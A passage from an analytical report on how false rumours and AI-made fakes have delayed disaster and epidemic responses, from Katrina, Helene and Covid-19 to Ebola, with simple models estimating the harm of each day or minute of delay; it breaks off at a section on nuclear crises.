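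### Rescuers who turned back after Katrina

Hurricane Katrina reached New Orleans on 29 August 2005. Within days, broadcasters were reporting murders and sniper fire. The mayor and the police chief repeated such stories on national television, including a claim that armed gangs were killing people in the Superdome, a stadium used as a shelter.

One result was that police were moved from rescue work to dealing with looting. US House investigators describe others in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006). About 1,000 employees of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) were due in the city on Wednesday 31 August but turned back over security concerns, according to the governor's chief of staff. Drivers carrying water, food and medicine were afraid to enter without National Guard escorts, which took troops away from relief work. Some residents of less damaged districts stayed at home because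 they feared looters. Senate investigators found in *Public Safety and Security* that a medical team left the Superdome, some search-and-rescue crews suspended their work, and utility workers put off repairing communications.

Later checks contradicted the worst stories. Six people died in the Superdome, none as a result of crime, and the Senate investigators could confirm only one attempted violent crime there. Guards who searched the 25,000 to 30,000 people entering found 50 weapons. No helicopter had a bullet hole, and some of the shots may have come from trapped people trying to attract rescuers. The Times-Picayune, the city's newspaper, had reported 30 to 40 bodies in a freezer at the Convention Center, another large shelter. Recovery teams found four bodies in the whole building. Brian Thevenot, who wrote the freezer story, explains in *Myth Making in New Orleans* that no soldier had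 seen the bodies. He corrected the story on 26 September, four weeks after the storm.

Neither inquiry added up the hours lost. The easiest loss to count is the 1,000 working days lost for each day that the 1,000 FEMA employees stayed away, but flooded roads and dead radios might have wasted some of that time anyway. Some of the danger was also real. Looters broke into shops, and a police captain who saw muzzle flashes at the Convention Center suggested that crimes there went unreported because the building remained dangerous, police lacked the resources to investigate, and witnesses scattered after the evacuation. Katrina is good evidence that false reports changed responders' decisions, because the people involved gave fear of violence as their reason, but it is poor evidence of how much time was lost to the false part of those reports.

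The rumours spread without social media. On 1 September, a senior state emergency official told colleagues that rumour control would be "key". City leaders kept repeating unconfirmed stories, and the mayor later testified that managing rumours had taken up far too much of their time.

### The threat to FEMA workers after Helene

After Hurricane Helene devastated western North Carolina in late September 2024, a rumour spread online that the government planned to seize the ruined village of Chimney Rock and bulldoze the bodies under the rubble. Users also claimed that FEMA was refusing to help people, and some urged militias to go after the agency.

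Just before 1 p.m. on Saturday 12 October, soldiers phoned the county sheriff's office because a petrol-station attendant had told them that a customer was threatening FEMA workers, according to *Rutherford County man arrested for FEMA threats*. Around 1 p.m., a US Forest Service official emailed other agencies that FEMA had advised all federal responders to leave the county at once. The email said that National Guard troops had met two trucks of armed militia "out hunting FEMA". According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, crews stopped clearing trees from dozens of blocked roads, and other groups stopped delivering supplies. Staff were back in place by Sunday afternoon, about a day later.

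Police arrested one man, William Parsons, that Saturday night, and there was no militia. According to ABC News' *Man accused of making threat says he believed social media reports*, Parsons said he had believed social media posts about FEMA withholding supplies, and that he stayed to volunteer once he saw the posts were wrong. The sheriff's spokesman doubted this account because Parsons had a rifle and two handguns.

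The evidence linking false information to a delay is more complete here than in anything from Katrina. It includes a named person who gave a false claim as his motive, and the times of the threat, the stop and the restart. But two pieces of false information contributed to the lost day. The posts apparently motivated Parsons, and then somebody in the official chain misreported one man's vague threat as two trucks of gunmen. The email went out at about the time the sheriff's office first heard of the threat, before anyone could have investigated it.

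The effects went beyond one county. In neighbouring McDowell County, team leaders kept a road-clearing crew from going out on the Sunday. In Barnardsville, in Buncombe County, a FEMA team left early while a resident was about to submit her application for aid. FEMA also moved its door-to-door teams to fixed sites for about two days, until Monday 14 October. FEMA (2024) said that search and rescue and other life-safety work continued throughout. The Forest Service official's account casts some doubt on this, because the road clearing was meant to help search-and-rescue crews. But the storm had passed two weeks earlier, so most of the work that stopped was recovery, not rescue.

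Rumours also used up staff time. McChrystal Group's *Hurricane Helene After Action Review*, done for the state, reports that 43% of about 100 responders surveyed agreed that false information had hurt their team's work. The reviewers concluded that unverified reports had sent scarce resources to the wrong places and that correcting them had taken substantial staff time, but did not count the hours. Rutherford County's sheriff spent days refuting claims about lithium sales and buried bodies, according to the NZ Herald. The county had few people available for such work and had to ask its public transit director, Kerry Giles, to answer the phones and handle the press, as Long (2026) reports in *After the Flood Came the Lies*.

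Respondents' agreement that something hurt the response does not show how much it hurt. In the same survey, 58% said that resources had not gone where they should, which the review attributes mainly to poor tracking of requests, too few staff and a communications blackout. Some county managers waited more than an hour to get a message through the state's radio system, but that measured delay came from overload, not falsehoods.

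False rumours may have led some survivors to delay asking for help. A senior FEMA official said that conspiracy theories were stopping people from registering for aid, but he gave no figures (Barr, 2024, *As Trump pushes false FEMA claims, officials warn of 'extremely damaging' impacts*). Bittle describes a similar rumour after the 2023 Maui fires, that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied. Late applications had other causes too. *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that many survivors of Helene and other disasters could not get through to FEMA's helpline. Registration data don't show whether people gave up because of long waits on the phone or because they feared losing their homes.

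### False calls for help

Responders also lose time sorting false posts from real ones when phone lines fail and they search social media for people who need rescue.

Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology examined roughly 1,100 calls for rescue posted on X in the 24 hours after the Noto Peninsula earthquake of 1 January 2024, and judged about one in ten to be false. After the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, it had found one false call among nearly 600. X began paying users for popular posts in 2023, which may explain part of the rise. These figures don't measure how many crews went to an address where nobody needed them.

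A small number of false calls can cause a long delay if the people checking them are already busy. Suppose a desk receives ten genuine calls an hour and can check twelve. If calls arrive at random and the time each check takes also varies at random, the average time from a call's arrival to the end of its check is

*T* = 1 / (*c* − *a*) hours,

where *c* is the number of calls the desk can check in an hour and *a* is the number that arrive. With ten arriving, *T* is half an hour. One false call an hour raises *a* to eleven and *T* to a full hour. A desk that could check 20 calls an hour would barely notice, since *T* would rise from 6 minutes to less than 7. The same falsehood therefore does far more harm to an understaffed service.

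Genuine calls can also overload the desk. Rutherford County's emergency operators received more than 500 missing-person requests within hours of Helene, Giles told Long. Search teams used two separate mapping systems and had no shared list of missing people, so they visited some homes three or four times, McChrystal Group found. False calls add to a queue that poor systems have already lengthened. Staff can shorten the queue by ignoring unconfirmed posts, but they will then miss some people who need help and will have no record of the calls they missed.

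AI can generate false reports that look like evidence. Early on 4 December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, learned of an online picture of a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster. It stopped trains at about 00:30, inspected the bridge, found it sound and reopened the line at about 02:00. BBC News reported that the picture was apparently AI-made and that the stoppage delayed 32 trains. This is one of the few cases in which the length of a delay caused by a fake is known. Stopping trains for an hour and a half at night is a minor disruption, but a similar picture could close a route that ambulances or evacuees need.

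### Intending to act and acting

The strongest test of how false information affects the public is a randomised trial that Loomba and colleagues ran in September 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was available. They recruited about 4,000 adults in Britain and another 4,000 in the United States. Three-quarters, chosen at random, saw five false social media posts about the vaccines, and the rest saw five accurate ones. Participants said before and afterwards whether they would accept a vaccine.

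Among people who had said they would "definitely" accept a COVID-19 vaccine, seeing false posts rather than accurate ones lowered intent by 6.2 percentage points in Britain (likely range 3.9 to 8.5) and 6.4 points in the United States (4.0 to 8.8). Falsehoods that sounded scientific were associated with larger drops. Because participants were randomly assigned to see false or accurate posts, the posts almost certainly caused the difference.

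But nobody in the trial was deciding whether to get vaccinated that day. The researchers also made sure everyone saw the posts, whereas a person scrolling at home might skip all five. Heidi Larson, one of the researchers, acknowledged that the study cannot replicate a real social media platform, according to Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*. The trial measured effects immediately after people saw the posts, so it does not show whether the doubts lasted a week.

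The effect may also be at the high end of what similar experiments have found. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reviews this trial alongside those experiments and concludes that the average effect of misinformation on intentions is small. In one of the other experiments, false information about Covid-19 slightly reduced intentions to be vaccinated and changed no other intentions.

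People often fail to do what they intend. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions and found that behaviour changed by about half as much. At that ratio, a six-point change in intent would produce a three-point change in behaviour, though the ratio is too rough to rely on. People can also do more than they intended. Only about 54% of the British participants said at the start that they would definitely accept a vaccine, yet by early 2022 about nine in ten people aged 12 or over had received at least one dose.

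The gap could be even wider in an evacuation, because leaving depends on having a car, fuel and the family in one place. The trial also recorded whether people said they would act, but not when, so it could not detect a falsehood that only delayed them.

### Two accounts of the virus on Fox News

Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2020) measured timing in *Misinformation During a Pandemic*. They compared the audiences of two popular evening programmes on Fox News, a conservative American channel. Tucker Carlson warned viewers about the coronavirus from early February 2020. Sean Hannity, whose show followed Carlson's, mostly played it down until mid-March. The two hosts had similar audiences and politics, so this comparison is fairer than one between Fox viewers and everybody else.

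The researchers surveyed 1,045 Fox News viewers aged 55 or over and asked when they had first changed their behaviour because of the virus, for example by washing their hands more or cancelling travel. Carlson's viewers reported doing so about a week earlier than Hannity's. Counties where Hannity's audience was larger relative to Carlson's by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between counties, had about 30% more recorded cases in mid-March and 20% to 25% more deaths two weeks later.

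People choose what they watch, so cautious viewers may simply have preferred Carlson. The researchers therefore used local differences in when people watch television, which affect which of the two programmes they see but should have nothing to do with the virus. The results held, and the gap between counties shrank after Hannity changed his tone. Simonov and colleagues (2020) used phone-location data and Fox's position in local cable line-ups to show that watching more Fox News made people less likely to stay at home. Both studies give reasonable grounds for concluding that what people watched changed how they behaved.

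The comparison is weakened by its reliance on dates that viewers recalled weeks later and on recorded cases, which depended on how much testing a county did. Hannity offered opinion and reassurance as much as false facts, so the study is about misleading coverage in a broad sense. He was also a trusted presenter who repeated the same message almost every weeknight for weeks. A stranger's video that a resident sees once during an evacuation is a much weaker influence, although the resident has much less time to discover the mistake.

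### Ebola beliefs in Beni and Butembo

The best-known survey of false beliefs in an outbreak was done during eastern Congo's 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic. *Institutional trust and misinformation in the response to the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak* (Vinck, Pham and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 961 adults in the cities of Beni and Butembo in the first half of September 2018, weeks after the outbreak began. The researchers chose neighbourhoods and respondents at random, which is hard to do in a conflict zone and makes the sample unusually good.

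About a quarter of respondents believed that the Ebola outbreak was not real, and fewer than a third trusted local authorities to represent their interests. People who held false beliefs or distrusted institutions were less likely to say they would accept an Ebola vaccine or seek care at a formal health facility. The association was much stronger for distrust than for false belief, though the two were measured on different scales.

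A survey taken at one moment cannot show that the beliefs kept people away from care, because distrust alone could produce the pattern. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 300 distrust the authorities. Of those 300, 60% think Ebola is invented, and 40% would go to a hospital whether or not they think so. Of the other 700, 10% think it is invented, and 90% would go whether or not they think so. In total, 250 people think Ebola is invented, and 135 of them (54%) would go to a hospital, compared with 615 (82%) of the 750 who think it is real. The gap is 28 points, although the belief has no effect on anyone's willingness to go.

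Vinck and colleagues adjusted for trust and other characteristics, which removes some of this problem. But they could adjust only for what they had measured, and they had no record of what respondents did when they fell ill. Their published margins of error are also far too narrow for a sample of 961, perhaps because the calculation treated population weights as extra respondents. The survey shows that false belief was common and occurred in the same people as reluctance to seek care. It does not show whether correcting the belief would have brought anyone to a clinic sooner.

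### Whether false alarms weaken the next warning

False information could also cause delays later if people who responded to a nonexistent danger ignore the next warning. Research on this "cry wolf" effect is mostly about official warnings, especially American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the recent share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more. The study did not measure how many people took shelter. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways, such as having more mobile homes, and statistical controls can account for only some of these differences.

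Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) looked at behaviour more directly in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which combines four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents said they took shelter. Residents also overestimated the warnings' accuracy. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to report taking shelter.

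An experiment suggests how both findings could be right. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice from a computer program. The researchers varied how often the program raised a false alarm. Participants followed its advice less when false alarms were much more frequent, but a small difference in the rate had no clear effect. The experiment gives strong evidence of cause, but it was not very realistic because participants risked only points in a game.

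Most people therefore seem to forgive an occasional false alarm, but a long run of them probably reduces the response modestly. Nobody has a reliable figure for the change in how many people act. The findings apply only indirectly to AI fakes, because a fake video does not come from the agency that sounds the siren. They would apply more directly if fakes often led officials to issue warnings, as the Lancaster picture led a railway to stop its trains.

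### What AI adds to the delay

None of these trials and surveys compared AI-made falsehoods with other kinds, so they don't measure AI's own effect on protective action. AI-made pictures circulated after Helene, and the North Carolina Department of Public Safety's *Ground Truth* page warned residents that they did not show real conditions. But the published accounts of the stand-down in Rutherford County mention false posts and threats, not AI.

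Claims that AI slows emergency work often rest on evidence about falsehoods in general. *AI-Accelerated Disinformation in Crisis Scenarios*, a July 2026 policy memo by Oh, Kolla and colleagues, argues that AI falsehoods already divert responders. Its deadliest example is a report that about 800 people died after drinking methanol as a supposed cure for Covid-19, but this happened before generative AI was in wide use. For the Maui fires, it cites agencies' complaints that fabricated reports took up investigators' time, but doesn't say how much. Both examples make the general danger of falsehoods plausible, but neither shows how much AI contributed.

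### A trial during a real evacuation

Researchers cannot ethically show false videos to people in the path of a hurricane. They could, however, randomise protection from them. Before the storm season, a platform and an independent research team would publish a plan and agree it with emergency managers. They would then divide a threatened coast into neighbourhoods and assign each to one of three groups by chance:

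- In the first group, the platform would run as usual.
- In the second, it would hold back unverified AI-made footage of the area until a reviewer had checked it.
- In the third, it would hold back all unverified footage of the area, whether or not AI had made it.

Researchers would use anonymised phone-location data to measure how long residents took to leave after the evacuation order, and how many never left. If the third group left sooner than the first, unverified footage was delaying people. If the second group also left sooner than the first, AI-made footage caused part of the delay; if not, it added little. Results from the third group would also show any harm from holding back genuine footage, which might have persuaded people to go.

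The trial would have to be large, because people leave at very different times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* / *d*)²

people, where *s* is the standard deviation of departure times and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. If departures in a hurricane have a standard deviation of 12 hours and the researchers want to detect a delay of one hour, *n* is about 2,260. Neighbours tend to leave at similar times, so each one adds less information than a stranger would. With 100 phones in each neighbourhood and a modest correlation of 0.05 between neighbours' departure times, the number rises about sixfold, to some 135 neighbourhoods in each group. A major hurricane threatens enough of them.

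Responders could take part in a simpler trial at any time. Dispatch teams would work through the same simulated disaster, with false calls making up none, 10% or 20% of the total, and researchers would time how long each team took to send help to the genuine ones. Some of the false calls would include AI-made pictures and others old photographs. Agencies could also record when each stand-down in a real emergency began and ended, what prompted it, and whether the report proved true. With such a log, the Katrina inquiries could have counted the hours that responders stood down because of false reports.

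A tsunami would be harder to study than a hurricane. One coastal town does not have 400 neighbourhoods, so researchers would have to prepare the trial in many towns and combine the results of several alerts. They would need to do this before assuming that the hurricane result applies to tsunamis, because residents with two days' notice can search for confirmation, or mill, and still get out, while those with ninety minutes may not have time.

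## How much harm a delay causes

The harm a delay causes depends on what the hazard does in the meantime. An epidemic grows, so each lost day tends to do more harm than the day before. A tsunami arrives at a set time, so a delay harms a family only if it leaves them too little time to escape. In a nuclear crisis, hesitation may even save lives.

### Lost days in an epidemic

Infections tend to double at regular intervals early in an epidemic, because each infected person passes the disease on to about the same number of others. Suppose *N* people have the disease on the day officials could first act, and the number doubles every *T* days. After *T* days there are 2*N* infections, after 2*T* days 4*N*, and after a delay of *D* days *N* × 2^(*D*/*T*). Dividing by *N* gives the factor by which the delay multiplies infections:

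*growth factor* = 2^(*D*/*T*)

If infections double every three days, a two-day delay multiplies them by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, and a seven-day delay multiplies them by about 5. If they double every 14 days, the factors are only about 1.1 and 1.4. A week's delay in responding to the slower disease therefore does proportionally less damage than a two-day delay in responding to the faster one.

With a three-day doubling time, a week's delay multiplies infections about fivefold whatever the size of the outbreak, so it adds about 40 infections to an outbreak of ten and 40,000 to an outbreak of 10,000. Deaths rise in roughly the same proportion if the measures shrink the outbreak equally fast whenever they start.

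The formula overstates the harm from a delay once a disease starts to run out of people to infect. In a town of 10,000 where 4,000 people have caught a disease that doubles every three days, it predicts about 20,000 infections a week later. It is also unreliable for the first few cases, when chance can end an outbreak or speed it up. And it overstates the harm if people protect themselves before anyone tells them to. For example, if families avoid crowds when they hear of deaths nearby, infections double more slowly during the delay.

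The formula also leaves out how long a measure can last. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* deals with measures that a population cannot sustain for long. If people will tolerate only a few weeks at home, starting as early as possible may waste those weeks, because almost everyone will still be susceptible when they end. Waiting could also give officials time to learn about the disease, but according to the paper, an epidemic growing as quickly as Covid-19 did at first leaves effectively no time for this.

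### Lost minutes before a deadline

Suppose a hazard will reach a town 90 minutes after its first sign. Officials issue a warning at 30 minutes, and the drive to safety takes 30 minutes, so residents have 30 minutes after the warning to set out.

A simple way to model their departures is the exponential distribution, in which everybody still at home is equally likely to leave in the next minute, however long they have already waited. The share of people who leave too late is then

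*share too late* = e^(−*s*/*m*)

where *s* is the time to spare and *m* is the average time people take to leave after the warning. If they take 20 minutes on average, 22% leave too late. If confirming the warning takes longer and the average rises to 30 minutes, 37% do. In a town of 5,000, those ten minutes put about 720 more people in danger.

A late warning can do the same damage. If officials issue it at 40 minutes instead of 30, residents have only 20 minutes to leave, and 37% leave too late even if the average time they take is still 20 minutes.

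The extra ten minutes of checking do the most harm when people have about 24 minutes to spare. The delay changes almost nothing when people have hours to spare or no time at all, as Seger's threshold argument implies.

Real departures follow this curve only roughly. Few families leave in the first minutes, since they have to gather and pack, and a crowded road lengthens the drive for everyone behind. The average also varies a lot between places. In the US Army Corps of Engineers' example, where half the population acts within eight minutes, the same formula gives only about 7% of people leaving too late. Some people who leave too late survive by climbing to an upper floor.

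### What a week cost during Covid-19

Researchers estimate the harm from a delay by fitting a model to an epidemic, changing the date of the response and running the model again. In *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, Dehning and colleagues estimated that the virus initially spread at a rate of 0.41 a day in Germany's first wave, while people recovered at 0.12 a day. At the resulting growth rate of 0.29 a day, infections doubled about every 2.4 days and would grow by a factor of 4.3 during a five-day delay. According to *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review of such models, Dehning and colleagues' simulations showed at least a threefold difference in total cases when restrictions moved by five days.

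The review also describes a Chinese model's estimates of 40,991 cases by the end of April 2020 if measures had begun five days earlier, and 351,874 if they had begun five days later. The second figure is 8.6 times the first, which over ten days is equivalent to a doubling time of a little over three days.

Pei, Kandula and Shaman modelled COVID-19 in 3,142 US counties using cases, deaths and commuting data, as Lab Manager's *59,000 US Lives May Have Been Saved If Social Distancing Were Implemented* describes. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections* reports that, in the model, introducing the control measures of mid-March 2020 one week earlier would have prevented 32,335 deaths by 3 May, or 49% of those reported nationally, and 78% of deaths in the New York area. Introducing them two weeks earlier would have prevented 59,351 deaths, about 90% of the national total.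 The first week halved the deaths and the second removed about four-fifths of the rest, so no single doubling time fits both results.

These simulations move both the rules and the public's behaviour to an earlier date. In early March few Americans knew anyone who had died of the disease, and they might not have stayed at home as readily as they did two weeks later. The researchers acknowledged that they had simplified public compliance, economic worries and how governments make decisions. Their count also stops on 3 May, so some of the avoided deaths may only have been postponed. They answered that objection by pointing to countries such as South Korea and New Zealand, which acted in early March and kept deaths low.

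### The UK estimate and its critics

*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimates that locking down England a week earlier could have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a likely range of 15,900 to 38,400. Locking down a week later would have raised them to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700). The estimates come from a model fitted to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys in seven regions.

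With a week's delay, deaths would have risen by 117% in London and by 248% in the North East and Yorkshire, though with very large uncertainty. London's epidemic had started about two weeks before most of the country's, and the model was more sensitive to timing where the virus was less established.

Starting the lockdown late would also have caused far more deaths than lifting it early. A start one week later would have added about 84,000 deaths by July, while lifting it two weeks early would have added about 9,400 by December, with a likely range that included no increase. Infections were low and falling by the end of the lockdown, so a mistake then would have led to far fewer new infections. A falsehood that delays the first response to an epidemic is therefore likely to do more harm than an equally persuasive one that weakens people's caution near the end of a wave.

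In 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* adopted the estimate, concluding that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. Britain's statistics regulator objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026) that the executive summary overstated the certainty of the figure by saying that modelling had "established" it. The likely range given by Knock and colleagues puts the number of deaths avoided between about 10,000 and 33,000.

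Humpherson also found that the Inquiry had described the figure slightly inaccurately. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, confirmed that the simulation had brought forward by a week both the lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the lives saved by moving both, and moving only the lockdown would probably have saved fewer.

In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" was too definitive. He pointed out that the paper had not made clear how it treated the voluntary measures, and that the Inquiry had based its conclusion about timing on all its evidence, of which the model was one part.

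Other critics doubt that infections were still rising when the lockdown began. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, used daily deaths and the usual length of fatal infections to estimate when the people who died had caught the virus. They found that infections in England were already declining before the lockdown. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started put the peak slightly earlier still. Sweden never imposed a full lockdown, yet Wood (2020), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, found that fatal infections there began to fall only a day or two after they did in Britain.

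Knock and colleagues let the trend in transmission change only on the dates of major policy changes, and Wood and colleagues consider assumptions of this kind too restrictive. If Wood and colleagues are right, people had already slowed the virus before the lockdown by changing their behaviour, and the formula would overstate the harm caused by the final week of delay. They accept that lockdowns probably made infections fall faster. In *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of `Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'*, Johnson (2025) agrees that more mixing would presumably have slowed the decline, but accepts that nobody can know what would have happened without a lockdown.

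*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of orders shifted the peak of cases and deaths by only about a day, although the effect was stronger in regions that acted late. The timing could still have made a large difference to the number of deaths, because the date of a peak does not indicate its height.

Both sides' evidence suggests that infections fall when people reduce their contacts, and much of the dispute is over how much of that reduction depended on a legal order. If many people act as soon as they understand the danger, when they learn of it may matter as much as when the order comes. Poor information could then lead to deaths even if the government issues the order on time.

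### Starting late against Ebola

Ebola spreads more slowly than Covid-19, but a late response can still be very harmful if the outbreak is already large. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) modelled this three weeks after Congo declared its 2026 outbreak. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) used a branching process, a simulation that starts with one infected person and draws at random how many others each patient infects. In the main analysis, each patient infected about 2.5 others on average.

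The researchers kept 500 simulated outbreaks that matched an assumed number of deaths by 24 May, then ran each one for 90 more days. In the main analysis they assumed 50 deaths and varied the share of patients whom responders found and isolated, with an average delay of two days. If responders isolated 20% of patients, 65% of the simulated outbreaks reached 20,000 cases by 22 August, compared with 17% at 50% isolation and 1% at 70%.

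The results improve so sharply because an outbreak shrinks only when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If each patient would otherwise infect 2.5 others, responders must prevent about 60% of those infections. Isolating half the patients prevents too few, while isolating 70% can prevent enough.

Nobody knew how many people had died, so Mooring and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 and 200 deaths. They note that assuming more deaths is roughly equivalent to assuming a later response. They estimate that the outbreak most likely began around 19 February with 50 deaths, around 8 February with 100 and around 29 January with 200, which suggests that each doubling of deaths corresponds to ten or eleven more days of undetected spread. At 70% isolation, the chance of at least 10,000 cases was about 6% with 50 deaths and 42% with 200, so about three extra weeks of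 spread raised that chance sevenfold.

A lasting loss of cooperation could do even more harm than those three weeks. With 50 deaths, isolating 20% of patients instead of 70% raised the chance of 10,000 cases from about 6% to 85%. In this model, rumours that keep patients at home would therefore do harm mainly by lowering the share of patients in isolation, and counting lost days would miss most of the damage.

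Official case counts stayed below the worst projections. Herriman's update for 1 December, more than three months after the projection ended, put Congo's confirmed cases well below 20,000, though some cases probably went unrecorded. The model did not account for the fact that people might start avoiding the sick. Jennifer Nuzzo, director of Brown University's Pandemic Center, had warned in June against reading too much into the specific numbers, WFTV reported.

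### When rumour and disease spread together

In the growth formula, the doubling time is the same whatever people believe. Some researchers instead build models in which false beliefs change how fast a disease spreads. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation*, extended the standard SIR model, which sorts people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). They divided the population into ordinary people (O) and misinformed people (M). For the ordinary group, the equations are:

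dSₒ/dt = −βₒSₒ(Iₒ + Iₘ)

dIₒ/dt = βₒSₒ(Iₒ + Iₘ) − γIₒ

dRₒ/dt = γIₒ

Each letter stands for a share of the population. The first equation gives the rate at which ordinary people catch the disease, which depends on how many remain susceptible, how many people in both groups are infected, and the transmission rate βₒ. The second adds those new infections and subtracts recoveries, which happen at rate γ. The third counts the recovered. The misinformed group has the same equations with a higher transmission rate, βₘ. Since anyone can infect anyone, the risks misinformed people take also endanger ordinary people.

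For their main results, the researchers took nearly 26 million tweets about Covid-19 vaccines from 2021, estimated where some two million American users lived, and classed as misinformed those who had shared links to sites with low credibility ratings. Other users became misinformed if they had retweeted enough misinformed accounts, with the threshold set at one account in the worst case and 20 in the best. The researchers then used voting records and phone-location data to build a network of about 20 million simulated people, and simulated the disease spreading through it.

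In the worst case, infections peaked about two weeks earlier and six times higher than in the best case, and about 58% of the population caught the disease instead of 44%. Scaled to the United States, that is nearly 47 million more infections and over $143 billion in health-care costs.

Those figures depend heavily on two numbers that the researchers chose. They assumed that each day of contact with an infected person gave a misinformed person a 100% chance of catching the disease and an ordinary person a 1% chance. Nobody measured this hundredfold difference, and the researchers call the values "somewhat arbitrary". They took the number of daily contacts, 25, from research on life before the pandemic, and the average recovery time, five days, from official isolation advice. They also assumed that exposure to misinformation makes people take more risks, and their evidence for this came mainly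 from laboratory experiments. The study therefore gives an upper bound for one wave of disease under extreme assumptions, not an estimate of Twitter's actual effect.

A simpler version of the model in their supplement shows the mechanism with less extreme values. Half the population is misinformed, and βₒ is 0.3 a day. If misinformed people run the same risk as everyone else, infections initially grow by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 a day, so they double about every seven days. If their risk is three times as high, infections initially grow by 0.4 a day and double in less than two days. In this version, the higher risk brings the peak forward from day 60 to day 22, and an extra 29% of the population is infected.

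Smaller differences are probably more realistic. Suppose one person in ten is misinformed and runs one and a half times the usual risk. The growth rate rises from 0.1 to 0.115 a day, and the doubling time falls from about 6.9 days to 6.0. After 30 days of unchecked growth, there would be 57% more infections. False beliefs held by a small minority can speed up an epidemic without delaying any official decision, and they also make each day of official delay more harmful.

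People in the model cannot change their minds. In a real epidemic, somebody who believes that a disease is a hoax may start taking precautions when a neighbour dies. Misinformed people may also associate mostly with one another, and the supplement shows that this can protect ordinary people better while the misinformed suffer more. DeVerna and colleagues cite a Canadian expert panel's estimate that misinformation caused at least 198,000 additional Covid-19 cases and 2,800 additional deaths in Canada between March and November 2021. That estimate also comes from a model, and like the American one it covers all misinformation, most of which people wrote without AI.

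### AI's share of the cost

Thousands of people can die because of a delay that AI did little to cause. To measure AI's contribution, researchers would have to compare the actual delay with the delay that would have occurred without AI. Suppose a response starts seven days late, six of them because of slow laboratories and hesitant officials and one because of AI-generated falsehoods. The table assumes 100 infections on the day the response should have started.

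| Doubling time | Infections after 7 days | Infections after 6 days | Infections added by AI's day | Share of all infections added by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 504 | 400 | 104 | 26% |
| 7 days | 200 | 181 | 19 | 19% |
| 14 days | 141 | 135 | 7 | 16% |

AI caused one-seventh (14%) of the delay but a larger share of the extra infections in every row, because shortening the delay by a day removes the last day of growth, which adds the most infections. This is true regardless of when the falsehoods circulated, since without them the response would have started a day earlier.

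The same arithmetic also makes the institutions' share look larger. With a three-day doubling time, removing their six days of delay but keeping AI's one day would prevent 378 infections, while removing only AI's day would prevent 104. These add up to 482, more than the 404 infections the whole delay added, because each day of growth multiplies the effect of the others. It would therefore be correct to attribute 26% of the harm to AI and also correct to attribute 94% to institutions. A claim about AI's share is meaningful only if we know which other delays would have remained.

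The one-day delay in this example is invented, and none of the studies of Covid-19 or Ebola isolates such a figure. England's lost week in March 2020 came before generative AI was in wide use. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* attributes officials' failure to see how far the virus had spread to limited testing, poor surveillance and misleading assurances from the health department.

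In the evacuation example, suppose AI fakes caused two of the ten extra minutes that residents spent before leaving. Without the fakes, residents would have left after an average of 28 minutes instead of 30, and about 34% would have left too late instead of 37%. In the town of 5,000, the fakes would have put about 130 more people in danger. Issuing the warning ten minutes earlier, with the fakes still circulating, would have got about 520 more people out in time.

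## Nuclear crises, where hesitation can help or hurt

False information does most of its damage in an epidemic or a flood by slowing people down, but in a military nuclear crisis it can also do harm by hurrying them. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in half that time. Once satellites have detected a launch and officers have assessed it, a president may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire back. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so a leader who wrongly believes that an attack has begun could start a nuclear war.

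Waiting too long is often safer than acting too soon. A country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate after an attack, so its leader gives up little by waiting for proof. A country that keeps its weapons on a few bases might lose them all in an attack, which gives its leader a reason to hurry. Delay can also be dangerous, for example when residents hesitate to take shelter or when a government is slow to tell its rival that a launch was an accident.

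### Petrov's judgement

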